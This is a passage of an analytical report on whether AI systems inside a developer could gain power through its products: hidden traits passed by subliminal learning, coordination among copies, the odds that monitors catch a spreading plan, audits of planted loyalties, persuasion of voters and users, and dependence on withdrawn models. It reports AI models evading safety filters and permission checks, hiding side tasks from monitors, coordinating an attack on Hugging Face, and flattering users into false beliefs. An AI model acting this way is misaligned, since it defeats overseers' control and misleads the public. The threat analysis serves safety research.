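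Anthropic's reasoning also raises a difficulty for premise 4. The company estimated that a successful attempt would take far more data than a single session could produce. Many sessions would have to make compatible changes, or one session would have to influence the others, so the internal copies would need a way to coordinate before any product is involved.

Checking data works best when the harmful part is as recognizable as ChatGPT's goblins. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect, which they called subliminal learning, that leaves no telltale word to find. They instructed one model, the teacher, to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then gave it an unrelated task, such as continuing a series of numbers like 845, 778, 982. They then trained a second model, the student, only on the teacher's output. There was no mention of cats in the numbers, but the student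 sometimes became obsessed with them. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with public weights. Schrodi and colleagues found it in another small model, Gemma 3 4B.

The transfer largely failed when teacher and student had different base models. A base model is the model before the later rounds of training that give it its role and manner. One explanation is that two models built on the same base start with the same internal numbers, so training one to imitate the other, even on strings of digits, moves its internal numbers toward the other's. If the student started with different internal numbers, there is no reason to expect the same training to produce the same trait.

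A different base model may therefore protect a product more than a different name does. If a developer builds its next chatbot on the same base model as its internal coding agent and trains it on the agent's output, people who read that output might not see everything the chatbot learns from it. A chatbot built on a newly trained base model should be much less exposed to this effect, though it could still learn bad behavior from data that openly taught it.

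There are good reasons not to read too much into these experiments. An obsession with cats is very different from a plan with steps, and a real product learns from a large mixture of sources rather than one teacher. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them. If that is right, a developer that updates the whole model may see little of the effect. OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of its fine-tuning service, so the results on its models are hard to interpret.

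### Copies that agree without communicating

Copies of one model might also push in the same direction without communicating, because they tend to answer similar questions in similar ways. Suppose 10,000 companies ask the same assistant whether to renew their contracts with its developer or move to a rival. If a slight bias toward the developer changes 3% of their decisions, the developer keeps 300 contracts it would have lost. Such a bias is plausible. In automated tests, Anthropic noticed that models tended to take a more positive view of Anthropic and its leadership than of other leading AI developers, although this fell short of a tendency to sabotage anyone.

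Suppose that the internal AIs need one shipping company to renew by Friday, because they want to use its systems the week after. The 10,000 copies can't help with that just by being similar, because the company's name, the deadline and the reason all arose after the model was trained. A copy that tried to guess what the others wanted would mostly guess wrong, and its wrong guesses would look strange to customers. Similar copies can share a bias, but they can't divide up work or wait for a signal without instructions.

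Outsiders can also measure a constant lean fairly easily by asking the model the same kind of question many times, as Parikh's team did with elections.

Perhaps all copies of a more capable model could work out the same complicated plan from scratch in every session. In February 2026 Anthropic considered this unlikely for Opus 4.6, because the model was bad at complicated reasoning unless it wrote its thoughts down, where a monitor might read them. In one test, Anthropic asked it to complete a hidden side task while appearing to do only its main task. It succeeded 18% of the time when it could reason in writing where a monitor could see it, and 16% when it couldn't reason in writing.

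By September, Anthropic ranked Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks and at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It still seems unlikely that independent copies would arrive at the same detailed plan, since they would also have to guess the same facts about the world, but the reason given in February for dismissing the idea is now weaker.

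Anthropic tested directly whether copies of a model protect one another. It had a model monitor another copy of itself in situations where a misaligned model might overlook bad behavior, and saw nothing concerning. The samples were small, and Opus 4.5 did most of the grading. Researchers also spent tens of hours reading transcripts from important settings where one Claude model had scored or monitored another, and found no warning signs of deliberate tampering.

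Many copies can also misbehave without sharing an aim. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it examined. In those cases the model was trying to finish the user's task. This is a reason for concern about the model's judgment, but it gives little support to premise 1, which requires the copies to share an aim.

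### Whether a person would see a plan spread

If a common tendency isn't enough for the copies to act together, they have to communicate, and then people may find out. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that a single session of Opus 4.6 would be very unlikely to have the means to cause a catastrophe, so a copy that picked up a dangerous aim would have to spread it. The available channels, such as shared code and internal messages, carry plain text that software or employees monitor. If a large piece of text spreading the aim reached hundreds of copies over a few days, at least one person would probably see it. Most routes to catastrophe would take at least a few days to become irreversible, so the company could probably stop the spread in time. The first attempt might also fail, or cause erratic behavior that somebody noticed.

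The chance that somebody notices a plan depends heavily on how many copies it involves. If a plan reaches 300 sessions, and a person has an independent 1% chance of noticing it in each, the chance that somebody notices is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the chance per session is 0.1%, the overall chance falls to about 26%. These percentages are only illustrations, but they show how much detection depends on people reading what the copies write, which they will do less as AIs take over more of the work. The chances also may not be independent, because if one employee mistakes a message for routine business, the other 299 may do the same.

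The argument also assumes that the plan is too complicated to carry out without putting it into words, that whoever sees it recognizes and reports it, and that someone can still act on the report. Anthropic acknowledged that it had made only a modest effort to evaluate how reliably staff report bad behavior, and that its automatic monitors didn't cover every internal use. The argument applies only to deployments with safeguards like the ones inside Anthropic, so it can't simply be extended to copies that work for customers.

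Later events made it look less secure. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained about incidents in tests of the company's models. By Anthropic's account, the earliest happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one case, according to the letter, Mythos 5 correctly recognized that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. The incidents show that a problem can sit in a company's transcripts for months before anyone there finds it, though none involved a plan spreading through hundreds of copies.

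OpenAI's failure was closer to the situation Anthropic had described. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files during a test of their hacking ability. About 700 joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to an August investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Nobody at OpenAI stopped the agents before the attack, though the company traced it to them about a week later. The incident is evidence that copies can coordinate on a large scale before a person intervenes, but not that they had a hidden aim. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, so they were pursuing a task they had been given.

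### Audits of the next model

A hidden aim that reached the next product model would still have to go undetected in the tests before release. Anthropic has tested its auditing methods on models it deliberately made misbehave. In the exercise where Anthropic tried hardest to hide the bad trait, human investigators still found the trait in a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 and identified its cause. An automated auditor working alone found seven of ten odd behaviors in versions of Sonnet 3.5. It also rated four subtly misaligned versions of Sonnet 4 as worse than the ordinary versions used for comparison. In another exercise, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs among five versions of Sonnet 4.5.

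These successes involved weaker models than the ones companies now use, and Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained the three saboteurs to hide what they were doing. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits of outputs alone mostly missed a deliberately planted secret loyalty, while checks of the training data found it.

Together, the results support keeping good records of how a model was made rather than relying only on questioning the finished model. The records are useful only if auditors can trust them. An internal AI that could alter both the training data and the auditors' copy would remove much of the advantage.

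### Separation under limited and full dominance

Under limited dominance, humans can still keep the product separate from the internal AIs. They can build it on a different base, check its training data, keep records that the internal AIs can't edit, and refuse to connect internal agents to customers' sessions. It would then be hard for a hidden aim in something like Model 2 to reach the public. If the product and the internal AIs run on the same weights, people lose part of this protection. A bad tendency in Mythos would also be in Fable, and the filters would limit only some of its uses. But the copies answering the public would still have no information about a plan that the internal copies had made after training.

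Full dominance removes most of these protections. AIs that control training can choose the base model, write the training data and approve the audit. They can also change the product model's instructions. A separate product model would then mainly delay them, by weeks or months if they had to retrain it and by much less if it followed the new instructions.

A model that runs on a customer's own machines would stay separate for longer if the customer didn't install the developer's updates. Version pinning, in which a customer keeps using one version of a model, gives less protection if that version runs on the developer's servers, because AIs in full control of the company could change what those servers deliver.

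The internal AIs might also not act as one. Mythos 5 and Model 2 could have different aims even if they controlled a company. They might then compete over what the next product was trained to do, and either might have a reason to expose the other.

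## Influence on what users believe

The first claim in premise 3 is that a developer's products can change what people believe. They could do this in at least three ways. A chatbot could argue openly for a position, answer an ordinary question truthfully but choose which facts to include, or suggest words while someone is writing, so that the person makes a case they hadn't planned to make. Researchers have studied open argument the most, but AIs with a hidden aim would have good reason to avoid it because users can see it happening.

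### Open persuasion in conversation

Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans chatted with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, in a study by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 for Harris to 100 for Trump before and after exchanging three rounds of messages with the AI. They moved 2 to 3 points toward the AI's candidate, and about a third of that effect remained a month later, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*. For comparison, Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

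Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. Harris's share rose by 2.1 percentage points among people who had talked to the AI supporting her, and Trump's rose by 1.4 points among those who had talked to the AI supporting him. In a similar experiment with 1,530 people before Canada's 2025 election, the gains were 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. The gain for Poilievre fell to 2.5 points when the researchers told the AI to avoid facts and evidence. In Massachusetts, about 500 people discussed a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, a subject most of them had presumably thought about less than Donald Trump. The effects there reached double digits on a 100-point scale.

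A second large study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had nearly 77,000 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. Models moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale when told only to be persuasive, and by 10.6 points when told to supply facts and evidence. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

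In that study, two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by about 3.5 points in how far they moved people's views. The researchers believed that the versions were the same size and differed only in post-training, the later training that shapes how a model behaves. They estimated that training a model with ten times the computing power would add only 1.6 points. This bears directly on what internal AIs could do, because it means a developer can make its product noticeably more persuasive without building a bigger model, perhaps without intending to.

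Deliberate attempts to make models more persuasive had mixed results. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least a dozen draft replies would change a person's mind most, then sent the person that reply. This raised the persuasive effect of a small model with public weights from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of the older GPT-4o. For models that companies had already trained heavily, the same method added only 0.6 points on average. AIs trying to make a commercial chatbot more persuasive might therefore find that its developer had already made most of the easy gains.

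### AI against expert persuaders

The best evidence on how AI compares with skilled people comes from a later project by some of the same researchers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analyzed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in Britain. In the first three of their four experiments, each person rated their agreement with a policy, talked to either a human or an AI without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

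Randomly chosen online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points relative to the comparison group. Professional canvassers moved them by 6.9 points, the best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament by 7.2, and debaters by 8.3. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI models averaged 13.9 points in the first two experiments, and no individual human persuader in those experiments reliably beat them.

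Forty-three debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards they shifted people's views by 9.7 points, but the improvement over their earlier performance was too small to rule out chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from how much it can write. Debaters took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with how much people changed their views, and the number of accurate claims correlated less closely. People were also bad at recognizing falsehoods. Whether they thought their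 partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were wrong.

People give up nothing by changing a survey answer, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

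But little of this lasted. In September 2026 the researchers resurveyed 2,782 participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. In that group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. People who had discussed Save the Children received another £1, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much they gave.

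A two-point shift that remains after most of a year is impressive for one conversation with a stranger, but it is far from the "brainwashing" that Amodei warned about. These experiments show that an AI can change many people's answers a little, and a few people's a lot, if it tries to persuade them and they agree to listen.

### Selection and framing in ordinary answers

Suppose a voter asks an assistant what a proposed railway line would cost. The assistant could give the correct price and then mention either that the last project went over budget or how many people use the line in the next town. Both answers are true, and neither includes a recommendation. But an assistant that consistently mentioned the overrun could turn people against the railway without arguing against it.

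Someone secretly directing a product would probably prefer this method, but the experiments on open persuasion show only part of how well it would work. They suggest that people would have trouble noticing it, because listeners who can hardly tell true claims from false ones are even less likely to notice that an answer left out a true one.

People may also be less wary of an assistant they think is impartial. According to the supplementary material for the study by Lin and colleagues, the researchers told the American participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgmental, although Nature Asia (2025) reported that participants knew it would try to persuade them. If so, an AI secretly assigned to support one candidate changed people's preferences even though they had reason to think it was impartial. It still argued for its candidate once the chat began, which is easier to notice than leaving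 out the number of passengers.

Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which people's political views shifted after talking to chatbots that nobody had told to persuade them. This suggests that an assistant can have some influence without campaigning, but it doesn't establish that someone could direct that influence toward a chosen end.

An experiment unrelated to politics shows how readily people defer to a biased AI. Participants in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* judged whether arrays of 12 faces were more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI that, unknown to them, was biased. They changed their answer in about 33% of cases when the AI disagreed with them and in 0.3% when it agreed. Many people care far more about abortion or taxes than about the average mood of 12 strangers, so the result is probably a better guide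 to questions on which users have no firm view, such as which of two unfamiliar suppliers looks more reliable.

A developer can also decide what its model refuses to argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides in a dispute use the same persuasive AI, the company that supplies it could tilt the outcome by helping one side more than the other. It could do this without changing either side's mind, for example by giving a charity writing to donors, or a campaign writing to voters, weaker arguments than its opponents get. AIs in control of the developer could do the same.

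Parikh's election tests showed that commercial models can already lean strongly toward one party when forced to choose, but not that voters followed the models' lean.

### Suggestions while a person writes

Many people now write with software that offers to finish their sentences. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant set up to favor one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, these participants were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant as people who wrote without AI. In a survey afterwards, their own opinions had also shifted toward the assistant's side.

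People might accept an assistant's suggestion out of laziness and still believe the opposite, so a survey of their attitudes is better evidence of what they believe than the paragraph they wrote. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026) describes two further experiments, with 2,582 people, that tested for changes in attitudes on topics including the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. Participants again moved toward the assistant's position. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reported that few people realize they are being influenced.

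Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports a shift of about half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. That is about 12.5 points on a 100-point scale, so the immediate effect is similar to the 13.9 points that AI persuaders achieved in open argument. The comparison is rough because the questions and participants differed.

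The researchers also had some participants only read arguments written in advance. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the biased suggestions had a stronger effect than those arguments. One explanation is that people tend to move toward an opinion they write out, even if software supplied half the sentence. According to *Reactive Writers* (2026), writers also start evaluating and expanding on the AI's suggestions instead of searching their own memory for something to say. A writer who rejects a suggestion may still keep thinking about its subject.

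Williams-Ceci and colleagues told some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but both groups' attitudes still shifted. If this holds outside the laboratory, it weakens the common assumption that people can protect themselves once they know a tool is biased.

Writing assistants also reach influential people. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that some members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write their speeches. A slant that changed the views of 20 legislators might matter more than one that changed the views of 20,000 voters. But the participants in these experiments wrote alone, while a legislator's speech is also read by staff, party colleagues and opponents, so the effect on legislators may be smaller.

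### Distorted judgment in real conversations

All of the experiments so far used recruited participants. Sharma and three colleagues (two of the four were at Anthropic) instead studied how people were already using Claude. They used software to analyze 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could leave a person with false beliefs about the world, lead them to hand their moral judgments to the AI, or get them to act in ways that didn't fit their values.

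Severe potential for distorting a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. They consider this a lower bound, because people who act on bad advice may never come back to report it. They estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorting beliefs.

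Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the rating. Its ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose standard because the scale had only four levels.

Most of the distortion came from the AI agreeing with users. In some of the worst cases, it assured people that ordinary events proved they were under surveillance, or confirmed that they were prophets. The researchers found that it invented facts less often than it inappropriately endorsed a user's existing beliefs or sounded certain about things nobody could know. This resembles the GPT-4o flattery problem, and it is poorly suited to a coordinated plan because it pushes each user further toward what they already believed.

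The study does suggest that a developer could worsen the problem by accident if it trains its model to please users, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion. People who enjoy a misleading conversation are also unlikely to complain about it. Conversations with this potential became more common in the feedback users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know whether the models changed or the people leaving feedback did.

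How people use chatbots also limits what a political slant could achieve. About 40% of the Claude conversations concerned software development, where fewer than 1% showed a moderate or severe potential for distortion. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, and 5% each for health and for society and culture, but those conversations were less common. ChatGPT's users may well have a different mix of conversations, but not all billion of them ask it how to vote.

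### An illustrative election

An assistant that many voters use might still change only a small share of votes. Suppose that 150 million people vote in a national election and 40% of them, or 60 million, use the same assistant. If 10% of those users discuss the election with it, it could influence 6 million voters. If 3% of those 6 million change their vote as a result, the assistant has changed 180,000 votes, or 0.12% of the total.

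All these inputs are illustrative, but there is some evidence about the last one. In the US experiment, Lin and colleagues found gains of 2.1 and 1.4 percentage points immediately after a conversation, so 3 in 100 is somewhat high for a presidential election. It would be low for the Canadian experiment. The calculation also assumes that every change favors the same candidate.

| Assumptions | Use the assistant | Of those, discuss the election | Of those, change their vote | Voters moved | Share of all voters |
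|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 40% | 10% | 3 in 100 | 180,000 | 0.12% |
| A third of the effect lasts until the vote | 40% | 10% | 1 in 100 | 60,000 | 0.04% |
| Few people discuss the election, and the effect is small | 40% | 2% | 1 in 100 | 12,000 | 0.008% |
| Many people discuss it, and the effect is as large as Poilievre's gain | 60% | 30% | 7 in 100 | 1,890,000 | 1.26% |

Whether 0.12% matters depends on how close the election is. In 2020, Joe Biden won Georgia by just under 12,000 votes out of about five million. At the starting rate, 6,000 Georgians would change their vote. If all of them switched from Biden to Trump, the margin would shift by 12,000 votes, just enough to reverse the result. The same shift would not change the result in a state that a candidate won by five points.

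In the high case, if 1.26% of voters switched from one candidate to the other, the gap would change by about 2.5 percentage points, enough to decide many national elections. But that requires almost a fifth of all voters to discuss the election with one product, and each conversation to be about as persuasive as a dedicated persuasion session in an experiment. An assistant that openly campaigned in 27 million conversations would also attract attention. Gentler framing to avoid that would probably have a smaller effect per conversation.

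So the starting case gives AIs some chance of changing the result of a very close election, but no dependable way to choose the winner. They can't use the product to make an election close, and they might not know beforehand which elections will be close.

### From experiments to ordinary users

People in experiments have agreed to give their attention, and most are paid for it. The participants in the expert study earned about £12 an hour, and their political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Someone who asks a chatbot when a polling station opens won't read 37 claims about immigration. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the experimental conditions would be hard to reproduce elsewhere.

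This objection is a strong reason not to use the headline figures to predict an election. But participants in the 2025 study stayed for seven exchanges on average, even though they could leave after two without losing their fee. The objection also applies less to writing suggestions, which reach people who are already concentrating on a subject they chose.

The fading of persuasive effects matters less when there is a deadline, such as an election, than when the aim is to change a society's opinions permanently. A voter who is persuaded the day before an election and changes their mind again a month later has still voted, and the winner stays in office for years. AIs with control over an assistant could wait until the week before the election to influence its users. People who talk to an assistant every day might also have the effect renewed each time. Hackenburg and colleagues list this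 as an open question, and it may be the most important one, because people typically use these products repeatedly.

Voters also hear from campaigns, newspapers and relatives, and they can use another company's chatbot. If a second assistant with an equal audience pushed the other way just as effectively, the two might cancel out. Political campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters, so one developer's product would also be competing with other AIs. Rival sources counter an assistant's influence most when the subject is well known. On an obscure question, the assistant's answer might be the only one a person reads. The effects in the experiment on the Massachusetts psychedelics measure were several times larger than those in the presidential one, and a bill on how AI developers must report accidents would probably be more like that measure than like a presidential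 race.

People might also stop listening to a product they think is biased. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this by having 2,144 Americans talk to GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party, and saw a photograph of Sam Altman with one of that party's politicians. Their agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4, which was 28% less than the 1.2-point drop among participants who got no warning.

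That is a real reduction, but the chatbot kept most of its persuasive effect even after a warning that questioned its neutrality fairly bluntly. People who saw the strongest warning argued back more. They also became less willing to use AI again to challenge their political and economic opinions. That might matter more over time than the 28% reduction, since a product can't influence people who have stopped asking it about politics. The model was also correcting mistakes in this experiment, and it might have been less persuasive if it had argued for something false.

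### Memory and more capable models

The main reply to all these objections is that future assistants will be familiar with their users, unlike the AIs tested in the experiments. Amodei's warning depends on this point. An assistant with access to someone's old conversations and email could identify which arguments had persuaded them before.

So far, personal information has made models only slightly more persuasive, if at all. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tried giving models a person's existing opinions and training them on details such as age, party and ideology. This increased persuasion by 0.4 points on average, and no method increased it by more than one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

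These results are strong evidence against the popular idea that an AI can find the perfect argument for someone from just their age and voting record. They are less informative about an assistant that has helped someone through a divorce and been right about their taxes for three years. Its advantage would come from trust rather than better-chosen arguments, and a 10-minute survey is too short to build that trust. Emotional attachment could add to the advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues caution in their 2026 study that AI's persuasive advantage over strangers may not extend to people the listener already knows. If familiarity makes friends persuasive, it might do the same for an AI, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

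More capable models might be more persuasive too. But if the advantage comes from the number of claims, it may be limited by how much users will read. Better models could still gain by choosing stronger claims or stopping at the right point. In Vargiu and Nai's summary of the 2025 study, a configuration that combined every persuasive technique moved opinions by an estimated 16 points, and by 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. It was also less accurate, so critics of a model that pushed persuasion this far would have more false statements to point to.

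### From influence to control

Even if an assistant had a large effect on users' opinions, the users would still decide how to act. A persuaded voter can still stay home, and a candidate who wins with an assistant's help has no obligation to it and may not know it helped. Persuasion works by changing what people want, so it isn't control in the strict sense, and it stops working if they change their minds again.

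To turn influence into a takeover, the AIs would need somebody with authority to give them power or legal protection that is hard to take back. A government might grant a company's AIs control over military equipment or pass a law that protects their data centers from shutdown. Public opinion could make such a decision easier, but officials would still have to draft it, approve it and keep enforcing it after the effects of the conversations had faded. None of the experiments comes close to testing these steps.

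Influence is more useful for preventing a decision than for obtaining one. Suppose a legislature is about to give a regulator the power to inspect a developer, and 52% of the public supports the bill. If an assistant's answers about the bill lowered that to 48%, some legislators might drop it. The AIs would gain no power, but they would keep the freedom they had. That freedom could be valuable under full dominance, when only people outside the company can still intervene.

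But AIs that ran a rich company could hire lobbyists and buy advertisements to oppose the bill, as companies do now. The assistant might be cheaper and more persuasive, and people might trust it more than an advertisement. But it would show slanted answers to millions of people, any of whom could save a copy. Under limited dominance, the AIs might do better to persuade the few humans who approve releases, whom they could reach through their ordinary work without changing any product.

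## Dependence on the products and the threat of withdrawal

If hospitals and banks couldn't work without an assistant, it could give internal AIs leverage even if it never changed anyone's mind. The best evidence on this part of premise 3 comes from occasions when people lost access to a model they were using.

A user's dependence on a product is the loss for each day without it, multiplied by the number of days needed to replace it. If a firm loses $200,000 a day when its AI agent stops working, it loses $1 million if switching to another supplier takes 5 days and $12 million if switching takes 60. The firm uses the agent equally in both cases, so usage figures alone don't measure its dependence. The formula is rough, because staff may find workarounds that reduce the daily loss, or unfilled orders may pile up and increase it.

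Dependence is operational when an organization's work runs through the product, for example when an agent handles all of a shop's refunds. It is skill-based when people have forgotten how to do the work themselves, or never learned. It is emotional when someone is attached to a particular model. The formula fits emotional dependence badly because a person who misses one model may not accept a replacement.

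### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. Thousands of people protested online within hours. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers, within 24 hours according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026).

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described work that relied on it. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Someone who used GPT-4o in a creative business called its removal without notice a huge blow. The posts came from only 381 accounts whose owners chose to use the protest's hashtag, so they show why people objected but not how common such dependence was.

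On 29 January 2026, OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o, this time giving two weeks' notice. OpenAI (2026) reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that the company had since made newer models warmer and added more ways to adjust their tone. That percentage probably understates users' loyalty to GPT-4o, because most users don't pay and couldn't choose it. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's audience would be several hundred thousand people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune* that users protested again, but OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

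Some versions of GPT-4o remained available through the API. But according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI removed the version closest to the one in ChatGPT a few days later, so users who missed the model could get only older versions, the newest fixed one dating from November 2024. The protest had delayed GPT-4o's retirement by about six months, during which most people moved to something else.

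### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, after Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, the US government ordered Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign nationals. Anthropic said it had about 90 minutes to comply, according to NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown*. It couldn't check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the order after about 18 days, and customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

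Many customers went back to the model they had used the week before. A medical AI group at Ashoka University in India dropped its plan to test Fable 5 and returned to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5*. The founder of a legal technology startup considered moving work to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Three days after the shutdown, Stan (2026) reported in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* that about 100 cybersecurity leaders had demanded that the government reverse the ban.

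In *「生成AIは大手なら安心」とは限らない*, 石川 (2026) judges that the suspension probably did little immediate harm to most companies, because they had only had the model for about three days. Akshat Jain, another startup founder, told Mint that losing it after a month would have been much worse, since companies would have built workflows and assigned budgets around it. The episode is good evidence that a leading model can become unavailable in an afternoon, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if firms lost a model they had used for a year.

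It did make some companies prepare. The research firm Forrester advised them to test a fallback model and list every workflow tied to a single model. It also told them to ask their software suppliers which AI models the suppliers' products use, since a company can depend on a model without having a contract for it. This preparation lets a company replace a lost product in fewer days, whether a government, an accident or a developer's own AIs caused the loss.

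### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers choose between models from several developers. SpaceX, which also owns xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor and proposed a cutoff of 12 November. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would follow its terms, because other companies owned by Musk had broken them. It also refused to supply Cursor with future models.

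Cursor could manage without OpenAI. Its co-founder Michael Truell wrote that OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic, though he also complained that Cursor had trusted OpenAI as "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Anthropic promised to keep increasing the computing power behind Claude in Cursor. Programmers could still use OpenAI's models by connecting their own API accounts, but not for autocomplete, background agents or automations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026).

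OpenAI never cut off access. It extended access when the deadline arrived, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the product Grok Build. Users got the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI got stronger protections over how others use its models and their outputs. Neither company disclosed the financial terms. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays speculation that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX wanted to protect a $60 billion purchase.

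So an open threat to withdraw a product may have won OpenAI a better contract. But the concession was modest and both companies stood to gain from a deal. A demand for political power would be much harder to settle this way.

### Outages and lost skills

Few researchers have measured what people lose when an AI product stops. An early chance to do so came in spring 2023, when ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks after an order from the country's privacy regulator. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered, and more people in Italy began using tools that get around blocks. The drop in output looks like a fragile result, because a later analysis by the same researchers, with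 far more programmers, found that less experienced ones briefly produced more without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) found in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* that the volume of stock trading fell during ChatGPT outages. Some investors were evidently using it to make sense of company news. But outages usually last hours, and a person can put off a trade for an afternoon, so the harm from losing a product for two months can't be estimated by multiplying the harm from a short outage.

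There is better evidence that people can lose skills. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced an AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomized, so a change in patients or workload might explain some of the drop. In an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students, Bastani and colleagues (2025) found that those who had practiced math with an ordinary chatbot did 17% worse on an exam without it than students who had never had one. A version designed to give hints instead of answers avoided most of this harm.

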